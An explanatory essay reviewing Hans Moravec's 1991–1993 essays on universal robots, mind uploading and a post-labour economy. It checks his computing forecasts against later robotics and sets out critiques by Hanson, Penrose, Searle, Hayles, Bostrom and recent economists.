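# Hans Moravec's essays of 1991–1993 on robots, uploaded minds and human succession

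## Moravec's work and "The Universal Robot" (1991)

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University for 25 years. Between 1991 and 1993 he wrote three essays for general readers, "The Universal Robot", "Pigs in Cyberspace" and "The Age of Robots". He forecast that robots would match people by about 2040, that the economy would need no human labour, and that human minds would be transferred from brains to computers. He expected machines to eventually outgrow humanity and thought of them as its descendants.

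Moravec came to these forecasts after working on robots that could barely cross a room. For his doctorate at Stanford, he programmed a cart with a television camera to steer itself around obstacles. The cart moved a short distance at a time, stopping to take new images and plan its path. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover*, Moravec (1980) reported that a 20-metre indoor course took about five hours, and that outdoors the cart avoided two obstacles and hit a third. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Stanford Cart in 1979*, each metre took about ten minutes on a computer that did a million calculations per second. According to Moravec's *Biography*, he moved to Carnegie Mellon in 1980 and co-founded Seegrid, a maker of industrial mobile robots, in 2003.

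The essays rely on an estimate of the brain's computing power that had already appeared in Moravec's book *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, 1988). Moravec's *Publications* lists where the essays were published. "The Universal Robot", dated July 1991, appeared that September in a volume for the Ars Electronica festival in Linz, Austria, then in the science-fiction magazine *Analog* in January 1992 and a NASA conference volume in March 1993, among other places. Moravec wrote "Pigs in Cyberspace" in April 1992. A library association printed it that year, and *Extropy*, a magazine for people who want to use technology to go beyond human biology, reprinted it in January 1993. "The Age of Robots" dates from June 1993 and appeared in English in the proceedings of the Extropy Institute's first conference, in spring 1994.

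The third essay, *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), overlaps heavily with the first, reusing whole paragraphs. It adds figures for computer speed and a long account of the economy, so it can fill gaps in the 1991 text.

### Why seeing is harder than reasoning

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) begins with a disappointment of the early 1970s. Computer programs could by then prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as a college freshman, but when laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. This gap between reasoning and physical skill remained twenty years later. Carnegie Mellon had built desk-sized machines that ranked among the world's top hundred chess players, but a robot able to find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been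 complicated and unreliable.

Moravec's explanation is that animals have lived or died by seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has organised large parts of the brain for these tasks. Reasoning of the kind that chess needs is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They overlooked this difference in ability because everyone can see and move well, and nobody outside the species competed with them at reasoning until computers did. By Moravec's rough estimate, an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

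Researchers call this contrast Moravec's paradox, usually with a passage of *Mind Children* in mind. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan (2026) revisited that book and objected that nobody has ever tested the claim. He argues that the pattern appears because AI researchers mostly discuss tasks on which people and machines differ. They are not interested in tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, like predicting share prices. He also doubts that reasoning is a separate skill, because outside closed worlds like chess it needs common sense.

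This is a good objection to the slogan, which people use to predict what AI will manage next. It is weaker against the 1991 essay, where Moravec complained that AI programs had no common sense and that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. He also tried to measure how much computing power perception requires.

### From a retina to a date

The retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion before passing signals on to the brain. Computer-vision programs do similar work, so Moravec used them to estimate the computing power needed to match the retina. He arrived at a billion computations per second, the power of a Cray 2, then one of the leading supercomputers. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, later explained that the retina processes a million image points ten times a second, and that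 a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. He scaled the retina estimate up to the whole brain and got ten trillion operations per second, or ten thousand Crays.

The other half of Moravec's forecast is the rate at which computers improve. He wrote that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, or doubled about every two years. He estimated that the computers on desks and in robots in 1991 performed roughly a million operations per second. They had to improve ten-millionfold to match a brain, which would take 47 years at that rate, until about 2038.

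Moravec treated software as a separate problem and put his hopes in robotics, which would add abilities a few at a time, in roughly the order animals had acquired them. He thought that copying the nervous system directly was slow and that conventional AI had done only about a millionth of the job.

### Four generations of robot

Moravec's universal robot was a mass-produced, general-purpose machine that would run different programs for different physical jobs, as a personal computer runs different programs to process data. He expected factories to buy it first and some households later. In his design, the first model had two or more arms with dexterous hands, a computer that performed a billion operations per second, and wheels on telescoping struts, because legs consumed too much power. Other companies would write the programs, for anything from cleaning bathrooms to weeding lawns.

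The dates and abilities below come from the 1991 essay. Moravec added the speeds, given in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), in 1993.

| Generation | Dates | Animal comparison | New ability | MIPS (1993) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | Reptile | Moves around, finds and handles objects, follows fixed programs | 1,000 |
| Second | 2010–2020 | Small mammal | Learns from its own successes and failures | 30,000 |
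| Third | 2020–2030 | Monkey | Rehearses tasks in an internal simulation | 1,000,000 |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | Human | Reasons about what the simulation contains | 3,000,000 |

Moravec explains the steps with the example of a robot that makes beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. A first-generation robot follows a fixed sequence of actions. If its elbow hits a cabinet while it chops the beef, it will hit the cabinet every time, and the owner must move the robot or ask the software company for a fix.

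A second-generation program has alternatives at each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, each with a numerical weight. Routines that Moravec calls "pain" systems lower the weights of recent choices after a collision, and "pleasure" systems raise them after a job well done. A robot that keeps hitting things with one hand eventually switches to the other. An owner could also train it slowly by saying "good" or "bad".

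Moravec's third-generation robot practices in simulation before it acts. It simulates a kitchen and its own body, cooks a dish many times, and adjusts its weights after a simulated collision with a cabinet as though the collision were real. Its first real attempt should then succeed. Moravec warned that building the simulators would take a large community of researchers, because they would have to supply everything a camera cannot see, such as the probable contents of a cupboard or the force needed to turn a tap.

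For the fourth generation, Moravec combined this robot with conventional AI. Reasoning programs in 1991 needed small amounts of clean information that people had prepared, and a camera's output overwhelmed them. The robot's simulator would hold the facts in a clean form, such as that the knife is on the countertop or that the robot is holding a cup. Moravec expected the AI industry to have the reasoning part ready in time, since such programs "should be quite superhuman" in forty years. From 2050, these machines, which he called his "mind children", could replace people in every essential task. The essay ends with a robot surgeon that moves a patient's mind into a computer.

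### Checking the numbers

The dates for the first and last generations depend on different rates of progress. Moravec predicts a thousandfold gain in computer power within a decade in the abstract, but over two decades in the body of the essay. The first universal robot needs a thousand times the power of a 1991 desktop computer, which at the slower rate arrives in 2011, just too late for the first generation. At the faster rate, computers reach the brain's ten trillion operations by about 2014, at least sixteen years before the fourth generation is due. Moravec did suggest giving the robot about ten processors, which would reduce the gain needed to a hundredfold, or thirteen years at the slower rate, but would make the robot cost more.

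The faster rate was about right for the 1990s. By the end of that decade, computer power at a given price was doubling every year, which is a thousandfold increase in ten years. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) described 1,000 MIPS as common in PCs. The first universal robot had not appeared, although the hardware for it had arrived on schedule. Moravec now raised the requirement to 10,000 MIPS and moved the date to perhaps 2020.

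The 1993 speeds have a different fault. Moravec labels a 3-million-MIPS robot "human-class", but in the same essay he repeats his brain estimate of ten trillion operations per second, or 10 million MIPS. Each earlier step in the table multiplies the speed by about thirty, which is what a decade of the slower trend yields, but the last step multiplies it by only three. Another factor of thirty would have given 30 million MIPS, three times the brain estimate. In his 2003 list, every step is about thirtyfold, from 10,000 MIPS to 300,000, 10 million and 300 million.

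Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power twice, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he compared switching operations in brains and in circuits and got one trillion operations per second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up an estimate for the retina by number of neurons and got ten trillion. For his 1998 book *Robot* he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. This hardly changed his predicted dates, because computing had become cheaper faster than he had assumed. He had expected a $10,000 computer to reach ten trillion operations per second by 2020 or 2030; he now expected a $1,000 computer to reach 100 trillion by about 2030. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he gave a later date, 2050, for robots that begin to rival human intelligence.

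The journal that published Moravec's 1998 paper also printed replies to it in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), by Robin Hanson and others. One commentator, Anders Sandberg, thought the retina a poor yardstick because it is flat, regular and highly optimised. His own rough count of signals in the cortex came to a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that the error could go in either direction. If computing power doubles every year, even a hundredfold error shifts the predicted date by less than seven years, or by about thirteen at the slower 1991 rate.

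### Hanson's challenge

Even an exact estimate of the brain's computing power would predict only when comparable hardware would arrive. In the 1998 paper, Moravec argued that AI advances as fast as its researchers get better computers. He wrote that their machines had stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 and that the field had stalled too. Hanson, an economist, was responding to that paper rather than the essays, but the essays' dates also depend on AI advancing as computers improve.

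Hanson asked whose computer sets the pace of AI progress. If it is the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. He also pointed out that Moravec's success stories, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they were so plainly limited by computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knows, where a faster machine would not necessarily help.

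Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for supercomputers, and that cheaper substitutes had disappointed. In 1992 he had tried his mapping program on a machine with 4,096 processors and got about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from the computer on his desk. He granted that human intuition needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as speed, and that other bottlenecks would appear if computers suddenly became enormously powerful. But he held that computer power was "the pacing factor" under existing conditions.

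He then offered a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary computers, whose price halves every year, reach human-level AI in year 20. If half the researchers were fired and the savings spent on hardware, the date would move to year 19. With only ten researchers it would be year 14, except that ten people could never get through the necessary trial and error in that time. Hanson answered that the model still lacked the most important part, which was how many trials the job takes and how that number depends on researchers and machines. Without that, he noted, one might as well stop all research until hardware is cheap and then hire millions of people.

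Hanson's argument was stronger. If trial and error takes time of its own, the hardware trend gives only the earliest date for a robot, as it did for the first generation.

### The forecast in late 2026

Moravec expected second-generation robots to have jobs everywhere by now and the third generation to be arriving. Humanoid robots are the closest product on the market to his general-purpose machine, and there are few of them. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 worldwide in 2025. Only a few thousand of those do any work, and buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. This is one founder's guess, but the accounts of Agility Robotics, which has the longest commercial record in humanoids, are consistent with it. The company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362,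 with no robot sales.

Households can order the NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot from the company 1X. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, says that a human operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it. Moravec expected even his first generation of robots to run on their own programs.

Laboratory robots are improving much faster than this suggests. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published fifteen household challenges for robots, including spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key. Within months a robot from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence had done eleven. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives an average success rate of 52%, with under nine hours of data collection for most tasks. Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the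 ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away. A different table, different lighting or a different sock may still make the robot fail, and each step towards generality seems to take ten times more data. If Holson is right, home robots will arrive no earlier than 2032, when Moravec expected the human-class generation. Holson also prefers robots with wheels to robots with legs, for safety, and a wheeled robot would be close to the machine Moravec sketched in 1991.

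The robots that did these chores learned from human demonstrations rather than from simulated practice, as Moravec's third generation would. People steered the robots through each task hundreds of times, and engineers trained a model on the recordings. Simulated practice is still common in robotics, especially for walking. Physical Intelligence accordingly treats Moravec's paradox as a shortage of data, because nobody writes down how to move an arm to clean a greasy pan. This view of the bottleneck is closer to Hanson's than to Moravec's.

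Moravec predicted progress in reasoning well. He expected programs to reason at a superhuman level by about 2031. That date looks cautious for mathematics, since language models were already solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level by the end of 2025.

Moravec was wrong about where common sense would come from. In 1993 he imagined telling a robot that water is running in the bathtub. The robot would simulate the tub filling, foresee the overflow and go to turn off the tap, and ordinary computer programs would later borrow this understanding from robots. Instead, language models learned much of this kind of knowledge from text, and developers now start a robot's training from a model that has already learned from text and images. The robot then already understands what a teapot is, as Holson told Scientific American. But that knowledge does not teach it to pour.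 When Physical Intelligence trained a standard vision-and-language model on the same chores, without the company's usual earlier training on robot data, the model failed every one.

Both kinds of model are neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting a large number of numerical connections. In 1991 Moravec listed neural nets among the "well publicized fads" of the 1980s, along with expert systems, the Prolog language, fuzzy logic and massive parallelism. In 1993 he gave them a role in second-generation learning, but in the 1998 exchange he still thought more specialised methods "much superior for robots". Massive parallelism also succeeded. Narayanan dates the breakthrough in computer vision to around 2012, when researchers ran neural networks on graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations at once. The main ideas behind those networks went back to the 1980s but had needed faster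 hardware, much as Moravec's theory implied.

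## "Pigs in Cyberspace" (1992): minds moved into computers

"The Universal Robot" ends with machines expanding into space and a patient awake in a robot body. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) follows both stories much further into the future. The essay is short and contains no dates and almost no robotics. It is about what machines would do with the universe once they had it, and whether a human mind could support itself there.

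### A universe made of computers

Moravec expected robots to settle space because people are badly suited to it. At first the robots would have plenty of raw matter to claim. As the frontier shrank, they could grow only by getting more out of the matter and space they already held, so competition would favour ever smaller and more efficient machinery. He compared this to the miniaturisation that has made computers a trillion times more powerful than mechanical calculators. Eventually every bit of activity would be a useful computation, and the settled part of the universe would become a cyberspace.

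The inhabitants of cyberspace would find it much bigger than the present universe. Better storage would pack more minds and data between any two points. Faster thinking would also make distances seem longer, because messages would still travel no faster than light. Moravec later imagines a mind that does a year's thinking every second. To that mind, the 1.3 seconds a radio signal takes to reach the Moon would seem like well over a year.

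He also estimated how many people would fit. The copy of the essay on his website has lost its superscripts, so 10⁵⁶ appears as 1056, but the text Asbahr (1992) posted to Usenet as *Hans Moravec's Speech* has the exponents intact.

| Quantity | Moravec's figure |
|---|---|
| Atoms in the solar system | 10⁵⁶ |
| Storage at 100 atoms per bit | 10⁵⁴ bits |
| One human mind | under 10¹⁵ bits |
| One person with a simulated body and surroundings | 10¹⁸ bits |
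| A city of a million people | 10²⁴ bits |
| Cities in one solar system | 10³⁰ |
| Cities in a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars | 10⁴¹ |
| Cities in the visible universe, with 10¹¹ galaxies | 10⁵¹ (should be 10⁵²) |

The last line is a slip. Multiplying 10⁴¹ cities per galaxy by 10¹¹ galaxies gives 10⁵², as does multiplying 10³⁰ cities per star by the 10²² stars that Moravec counts in the visible universe. His count of atoms in the solar system is also too low, since the Sun alone has about 10⁵⁷, ten times his figure. The planets together have only about 10⁵⁴, so machines that left the Sun burning would have room for about 10²⁸ cities, which is still a million for every star in the visible universe.

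Moravec considered his storage density conservative. He cited a calculation by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein which implies that the mass and volume of a hydrogen atom could hold about a megabyte, nearly a billion times more than he assumed. He counted only memory, which is a bigger weakness in his estimate than the assumed density. A stored mind must also be run on a computer, and he gave no figures for the energy this would take or the heat it would produce.

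### From a harness to a machine brain

Moravec brings people into this world gradually, starting with equipment that in 1992 existed only in a few experimental demonstrations. A person wears a harness that controls everything they sense and measures everything they do. In telepresence, the harness connects to a distant humanoid robot, so the wearer sees through the robot's cameras and feels the weight of whatever it lifts. The harness can also connect to a simulated body in a simulated place, which is virtual reality. Moravec also imagined a simulated central station with portals to real places and a robot body waiting behind each one.

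Moravec thought that within a few decades people might spend more time in such places than in their physical surroundings. As their bodies aged, they could turn up a "volume control" on their senses and strength. Later they might connect their nerves directly to the electronics and discard the harness and most of the body, leaving a brain on life support that rented robot or simulated bodies. When the brain began to fail too, electronic parts would replace it bit by bit until nothing biological remained. Moravec called this "downloading" a mind, though the usual word is now "uploading".

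A living brain has all the experiences until the last step, which Moravec covers in a few sentences in 1992 but had described in detail the year before in "The Universal Robot". In that account, the patient stays awake while a robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. The hand scans the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that models how that layer behaves. A screen highlights any difference between the program's signals and the real ones, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they match almost perfectly. The program then takes over, and the surgeon removes the redundant tissue, moves down a fraction of a millimetre and repeats the process until the skull is empty. When the hand lifts away, the old body dies, and after a moment of quiet and dark the patient wakes in a new one.

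The patient's new mind has a speed control. At a setting of 10,000, a friend's sentence seems to last for hours, so the patient alters their capacity for boredom. They then need more memory for the long trains of thought that follow. Friends soon complain that the patient has become more like the machines. The operation became known as the Moravec procedure. In *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, the surgeon's instrument branches into billions of tiny fingers that peel away brain cells and close off blood vessels as they go.

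### Could awareness fade unnoticed?

The mathematician Roger Penrose responded to the 1988 version of this scene when he reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990. In that version, the patient can press a button repeatedly to try out each simulated layer and check that nothing feels different. Penrose found the passage horrific. He argued that the cortex works so subtly that a patient might well not notice when a small part of it stopped working. As the surgeon took away more, less of the patient would be left to notice anything, and the patient's awareness would disappear no matter what the computer could do afterwards.

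Pressing the button cannot rule this out. If the simulation sends the right signals, the rest of the brain receives exactly what it always received, so the patient will report no difference, whether or not anything has gone missing.

Penrose also complained that Moravec had treated a disputed assumption as settled. He set out three positions:

1. Strong AI: thinking and consciousness are nothing more than computation, and it makes no difference what does the computing.
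2. The view of the philosopher John Searle: a computer could in principle simulate everything the brain does, but the simulation would not be conscious.
3. Penrose's own view: the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate, so the copy would not even behave properly.

If the first position is right, the patient survives the operation. If the second is right, the new robot acts exactly like the patient but feels nothing. If the third is right, the surgeon should eventually find a mismatch in the signals that no adjustment removes. Penrose's fear of an unnoticed death therefore fits Searle's view better than his own.

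Part of this debate took place on a nanotechnology newsgroup in January 1990. The moderator, who signed as JoSH and called himself a "candidate uploader", was not worried by Searle. He said that Penrose had at least made a testable claim, which would be wrong if engineers could build smart machines. Lovejoy (1990), in *Re: Review of Penrose's review of Moravec*, replied that only behaviour is testable. A machine could do everything a brain does without being conscious, and nobody would be able to tell. He still thought that a machine built on the same mechanisms as the brain would almost certainly be conscious.

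The testable part of Penrose's claim has fared badly. He wrote that computers would never achieve "genuine understanding, insight, or intelligence", which is hard to reconcile with the olympiad results of language models. He could still deny that the models understand what they are doing, but he would then be taking something like Searle's position, which no machine success can refute.

Moravec answered Penrose in a 1990 open letter, *Letter from Moravec to Penrose*, which was included in the same 1992 volume as "Pigs in Cyberspace". He argued against the second and third positions again in two later pieces, but did not address awareness fading during the operation in either.

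The first was a review of Penrose's 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose had used Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to argue that human understanding is not a computation. For any reliable system of proof, one can construct a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". The system cannot prove it, yet a person can see that it is true. Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, replied with a comic dialogue in which a robot teases a rejuvenated Penrose. The robot points out that it can also see that the sentence is true, by running a separate proof system. It then offers him the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Penrose cannot believe this without making a mistake, although everyone else can see that it is true. People have blind spots of the same kind, so the argument does not show that they are superior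 to machines.

The second piece, *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil* (Moravec, 1999), comes closer to the fading problem. Searle's best-known argument imagines a person who follows written rules to hold a conversation in Chinese without understanding a word. Moravec replied that Searle was looking for understanding in the wrong place. He argued that each second of conversation would take the person perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes, and that the understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper. He also proposed that consciousness comes from the ability to attribute beliefs and feelings. A mind that can attribute them to others can also attribute them to itself, and he thought this gives it an inner life.

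If Moravec is right, the patient cannot lose awareness unnoticed, because a simulation that still attributes feelings to itself in the old way has them. But Penrose and Searle would deny this, so the theory only restates the disagreement. Moravec also accepted an odd consequence of the theory, that with a complicated enough interpretation one could find a conscious mind in the moving particles of a rock. He answered that such interpretations are too complex for anyone to use, so these minds can never affect us. But if a mind can exist in a rock without anyone being able to read it, the patient's mind hardly needed the surgeon to survive, and the operation would only keep it where friends could talk to it.

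### Does a mind need a body?

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles opened *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with her reaction to the surgeon scene in *Mind Children*. She could not understand how someone as intelligent as Moravec could believe that a mind could be separated from its body. Even if the transfer were possible, she saw no reason to expect consciousness to stay the same in an entirely different medium. Hayles traced the idea to the 1940s, when engineers and cyberneticists began to treat information as a pattern that could move between materials without changing. She objected that information always needs a physical form, and that for people this form is a body with its own history.

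In a section of "Pigs in Cyberspace" titled "Mind without Body?", Moravec answered "Not quite". After twelve hours in a sensory deprivation tank, floating in dark, body-temperature water, people begin to hallucinate. He compared the mind to a television tuned to a dead channel, turning up the amplification in search of a signal. An uploaded person would therefore need at least a simulated body to stay sane. His example of a truly bodiless mind was a chess program, which works with a compact mathematical description of the game and has no information about boards or opponents. He wrote that its consciousness is "pure chess". This assumes that a chess program is conscious, which few of his critics would have granted.

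Hayles and Moravec therefore agreed that a human mind depends on having a body, but disagreed about whether a simulated body would be enough. Moravec also expected an uploaded mind to change. In his 1991 essay, the patient's friends already complain about the change, and in 1992 he gave an economic reason why it would go much further.

### Paying for memory

In Moravec's fully developed cyberspace, uploaded people live alongside programs that have become at least as clever as they are. Everyone must earn memory and computing time, the essentials of life there. Some inhabitants convert raw matter into computers, and others invent better computers or write programs that customers can add to their own minds. There are also agents, banks and artists. Inhabitants that earn too little shrink and disappear, or merge with others, much as companies do.

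A human mind would be at a disadvantage here because it can deal only with things that look like objects and places. Other programs might have to appear as animals or demons, data as books, and money as gold coins. The human would have to pay for this scenery and for the parts of the mind that turn it back into ideas. Moravec compared the human to a diver in a heavy suit among "acrobatic dolphins". A few might make a living from art with a human flavour, but most would want to cut their costs.

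Uploaded people could begin by removing the simulated body, together with the parts of the mind that interpret the senses. A simpler program would supply only the details the person notices. They would still be slower than the AIs, so they might also buy replacements for some of their inner thought processes. Enough of these changes would produce a mind of great clarity that "could in no sense be considered any longer human". In "The Age of Robots", such former humans live in space, outside human law.

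Moravec's storage figures support only the first of these steps. He allowed a thousand times as much memory for the body and surroundings as for the mind, so removing them would cut a person's memory use by about 99.9 per cent, leaving a mind that still thought like a human. Any pressure to go further has to come from such minds being worse at the work, and Moravec did not estimate how much worse they would be. He also ignored people with savings. Someone who owned part of the cyberspace could rent it out and keep their simulated body as a luxury.

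The argument also assumes that cleverer programs are already there when people arrive. Robin Hanson, the economist who later challenged Moravec's account of AI progress, dropped that assumption in his 1994 article *If Uploads Come First*. Copying a brain requires a detailed enough scan, good models of brain cells and a fast enough computer, but not an understanding of how the brain thinks. Similarly, a programmer can run an old game on an emulator without knowing how the game works. If these technologies arrived before human-level AI, uploaded people would be the cleverest workers available.

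Uploads would not get rich, because they can be copied. A successful worker could have a million copies competing for the same jobs, which would push wages down towards the cost of the computer time. Hanson developed this scenario in *The Age of Em* (2016), where most of these emulated people, or "ems", work in virtual reality for close to a subsistence wage. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human, and many are short-lived copies made for a single task. Hanson kept Moravec's market and its pressure on incomes, but in his version competition favours the humans who work best, and they remain recognisably human because there are no AIs to sell them better mental parts.

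Hanson's scenario shows that uploaded people would not automatically lose out in a market for computing time. They would lose if AI arrived first, or if someone learned to redesign minds. By late 2026 Moravec's order of events looked far more likely, since AI had advanced very quickly and nobody had emulated a human brain. Even in Hanson's version the ems might have only a year or two before the next great change, although they would experience this as one or two thousand years if they ran at a thousand times human speed.

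### Are we already a re-creation?

At the end of "Pigs in Cyberspace", Moravec wrote that superminds would have about as much in common with humans as humans have with bacteria. People occasionally think about bacteria, even particular ones under a microscope, and he suggested that a supermind might sometimes recall a human being. A powerful enough supermind could recall a person in such detail that the person would live again inside the recollection. Some of these re-creations would be accurate and others embellished. If the superminds spent even a tiny fraction of their effort on the past, all of human history would run again many times, in many versions. He concluded that the present moment "almost certainly is" one of these re-creations, and that it most likely never happened physically.

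By his storage figures, the fraction could be tiny. A solar system's worth of memory could hold 10³⁰ cities, or 10³⁶ people with their surroundings. Only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so one part in a billion billion of that memory could hold the entire human past ten million times over.

Moravec first explained the step from many re-creations to "almost certainly" three years later, in *Superhumanism* (1995). He told Charles Platt that the robots would re-create our world any number of times, while the original existed at most once, so we are much more likely to be in one of the copies. If there were a thousand copies and one original, and no way to tell them apart from inside, the chance of being in the original would be 1 in 1,001. Moravec added that we might as well treat the world as real.

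He also told Platt that future machines could reconstruct human society by tracing atomic events backwards in time. In his review, Penrose had already called a similar claim in *Mind Children* "a total misconception", arguing that no computer could do the calculation and nobody could measure the present state of the world accurately enough. This is a strong objection to bringing back particular dead people. It weakens the counting argument much less, because that argument works equally well if the superminds invent the past.

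The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the counting argument its best-known form in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), which stated the premises Moravec had left implicit. The first is that a computer running the right program would be conscious. The second is that an advanced civilisation would have enough computing power to simulate its ancestors in large numbers. Bostrom supported this premise with estimates, citing *Mind Children* for one of them. The third is that if a given fraction of all people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we have no other evidence about whether we are, our own chance of being simulated equals that fraction.

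Suppose that a fraction f of civilisations like ours survive long enough to gain this power, and that each survivor runs N simulations of its ancestors on average. If a simulated history contains as many people as a real one, the simulated share of all such people is

fN / (fN + 1).

If one civilisation in a thousand survives and each survivor runs a million simulations, fN is 1,000, and 99.9 per cent of people are simulated. If each survivor runs only ten simulations, fN is 0.01 and the share drops to about 1 per cent.

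Moravec took it for granted that fN is enormous. Bostrom did not, so he concluded only that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations at our stage survive to gain the power, almost none of the survivors choose to use it this way, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. He thought it sensible to divide one's belief roughly evenly among the three. Moravec's only argument against the second possibility was that superminds would be so powerful that the slightest interest in us would be enough. But they might have none, or they might think it wrong to re-create people along with all their suffering.

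Both versions fail if Searle is right, because simulated people would then have no experiences and we could not be among them. Moravec's version has the further problem that his reasons for expecting superminds, such as the history of computers and the number of atoms in the solar system, come from this world. If this world is most likely a fabrication, those facts may be made up too, and they reveal little about the universe outside. Bostrom's simulators re-run their own ancestors' history, so in his version the facts inside the simulation should somewhat resemble those outside it.

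## "The Age of Robots" (1993): an economy without human workers

"The Age of Robots" (1993) covers a period that "Pigs in Cyberspace" had skipped, when robots do all the work and people still live on Earth. Machines take people's jobs in the early 2000s, humanity is retired by about 2050, and from 2100 machines and former humans spread through the solar system. Moravec had to explain how people without wages would buy anything and how they would control companies much cleverer than themselves.

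### How the money runs out

Moravec begins with the industrial revolution, when factories destroyed home-based trades and millions of people competed for a few jobs tending machines. After difficult political changes, working hours fell by half, which spread the work among more people and pushed up wages. He doubts that cutting hours could succeed again, because robots would replace so much labour that the average working day would have to shrink to almost nothing.

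Moravec expected displaced workers to move into services, until almost everyone made a living by amusing other people while robots ran "primary" industries such as farming and manufacturing. Today's service workers can buy food because people in those industries spend their wages on services. Robots do not spend money on entertainment, so each purchase of food would move money to the robot companies and little would come back. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford.

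In an invented example, 100 people live on an island, where 50 work in factories and 50 sell services. Everyone earns $100 a week and spends half on goods and half on services, so the factories take in $5,000 a week, and they pay it all back as wages. Robots then replace 40 of the factory workers, who start selling services instead. The factories' weekly wage bill drops to $1,000, and incomes keep falling until the islanders spend only that much on goods. Because they spend half their income on goods, their total income settles at twice what the factories pay out.

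| What the factories pay out each week | Total income | Income of someone who sells services |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 in wages to 50 workers | $10,000 | $100 |
| $1,000 in wages to 10 workers | $2,000 | $11 |
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| $5,000 in dividends to five owners | $10,000 | $53 |
| $5,000 in equal pensions to all 100 people | $10,000 | $100, half of it pension |

Moravec noted that prices would also fall, which would help anyone who still had some income but not people with no money.

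Moravec also pointed out that shareholders keep their shares when robots replace the workers, so dividends can restart the flow of money. On the island, total income recovers completely if the five owners spend all their dividends, but each owner receives $1,000 a week and everyone else lives by serving them. He compared this to feudal society, with robots as the serfs and company shares in place of land.

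### Shares for everyone, or a pension from birth

Moravec thought a majority with votes and plenty of free time would refuse to live under a class of hereditary owners. He took one remedy from James Albus, an engineer who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards. Albus wanted to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries. Citizens could live on the income from their shares, or work for other people if they squandered them. Albus had published the plan in 1976 under the name Peoples' Capitalism, and later judged that it had little influence.

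Moravec's other remedy was to extend US social security, which pays retired people out of current workers' wages. He expected the government to subsidise it from general taxes once the baby boomers retired. Taxes on robot companies could then pay for a growing subsidy while the retirement age fell gradually towards birth. He liked the word "pension" because he was describing "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

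Others shared both Moravec's hope and his remedy. Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, had argued that most people would rather do something other than their jobs and should welcome machines that eliminate work. The economist Richard Freeman (2018), in *Ownership when AI robots do more of the work*, revived the idea of shared ownership and proposed spreading it through pension funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds.

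A shareholder owns an asset, while a pensioner depends on the government continuing to pay. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose control of society as AI replaces them, even without a machine rebellion. They warn that a state that distributes the wealth from AI gains economic leverage over its citizens, who no longer have any over the state. Albus's trusts avoid that danger, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is safe either. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

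Moravec acknowledged that tax competition would also limit the pensions. He expected large countries to give way to small communities, or "tribes", which would set taxes locally while companies operated worldwide. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive its companies away and lose the revenue. Tribes would therefore have to keep their pensions modest or agree on a common tax rate, which would require the kind of large political union he expected to fade.

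### The same problem in current economics

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model to show why companies would keep replacing workers even if they could see that their customers were running out of money. A company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts every company in the market.

Suppose a worker earns $100 and AI does the same job for $30, so the company saves $70. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income, and workers spend half of what they earn on the industry's products. The industry then loses $35 in sales (0.5 × 0.7 × $100). If ten equal companies share the market, the one that laid off the worker bears only $3.50 of the loss. With these figures and very many competitors, companies automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profits.

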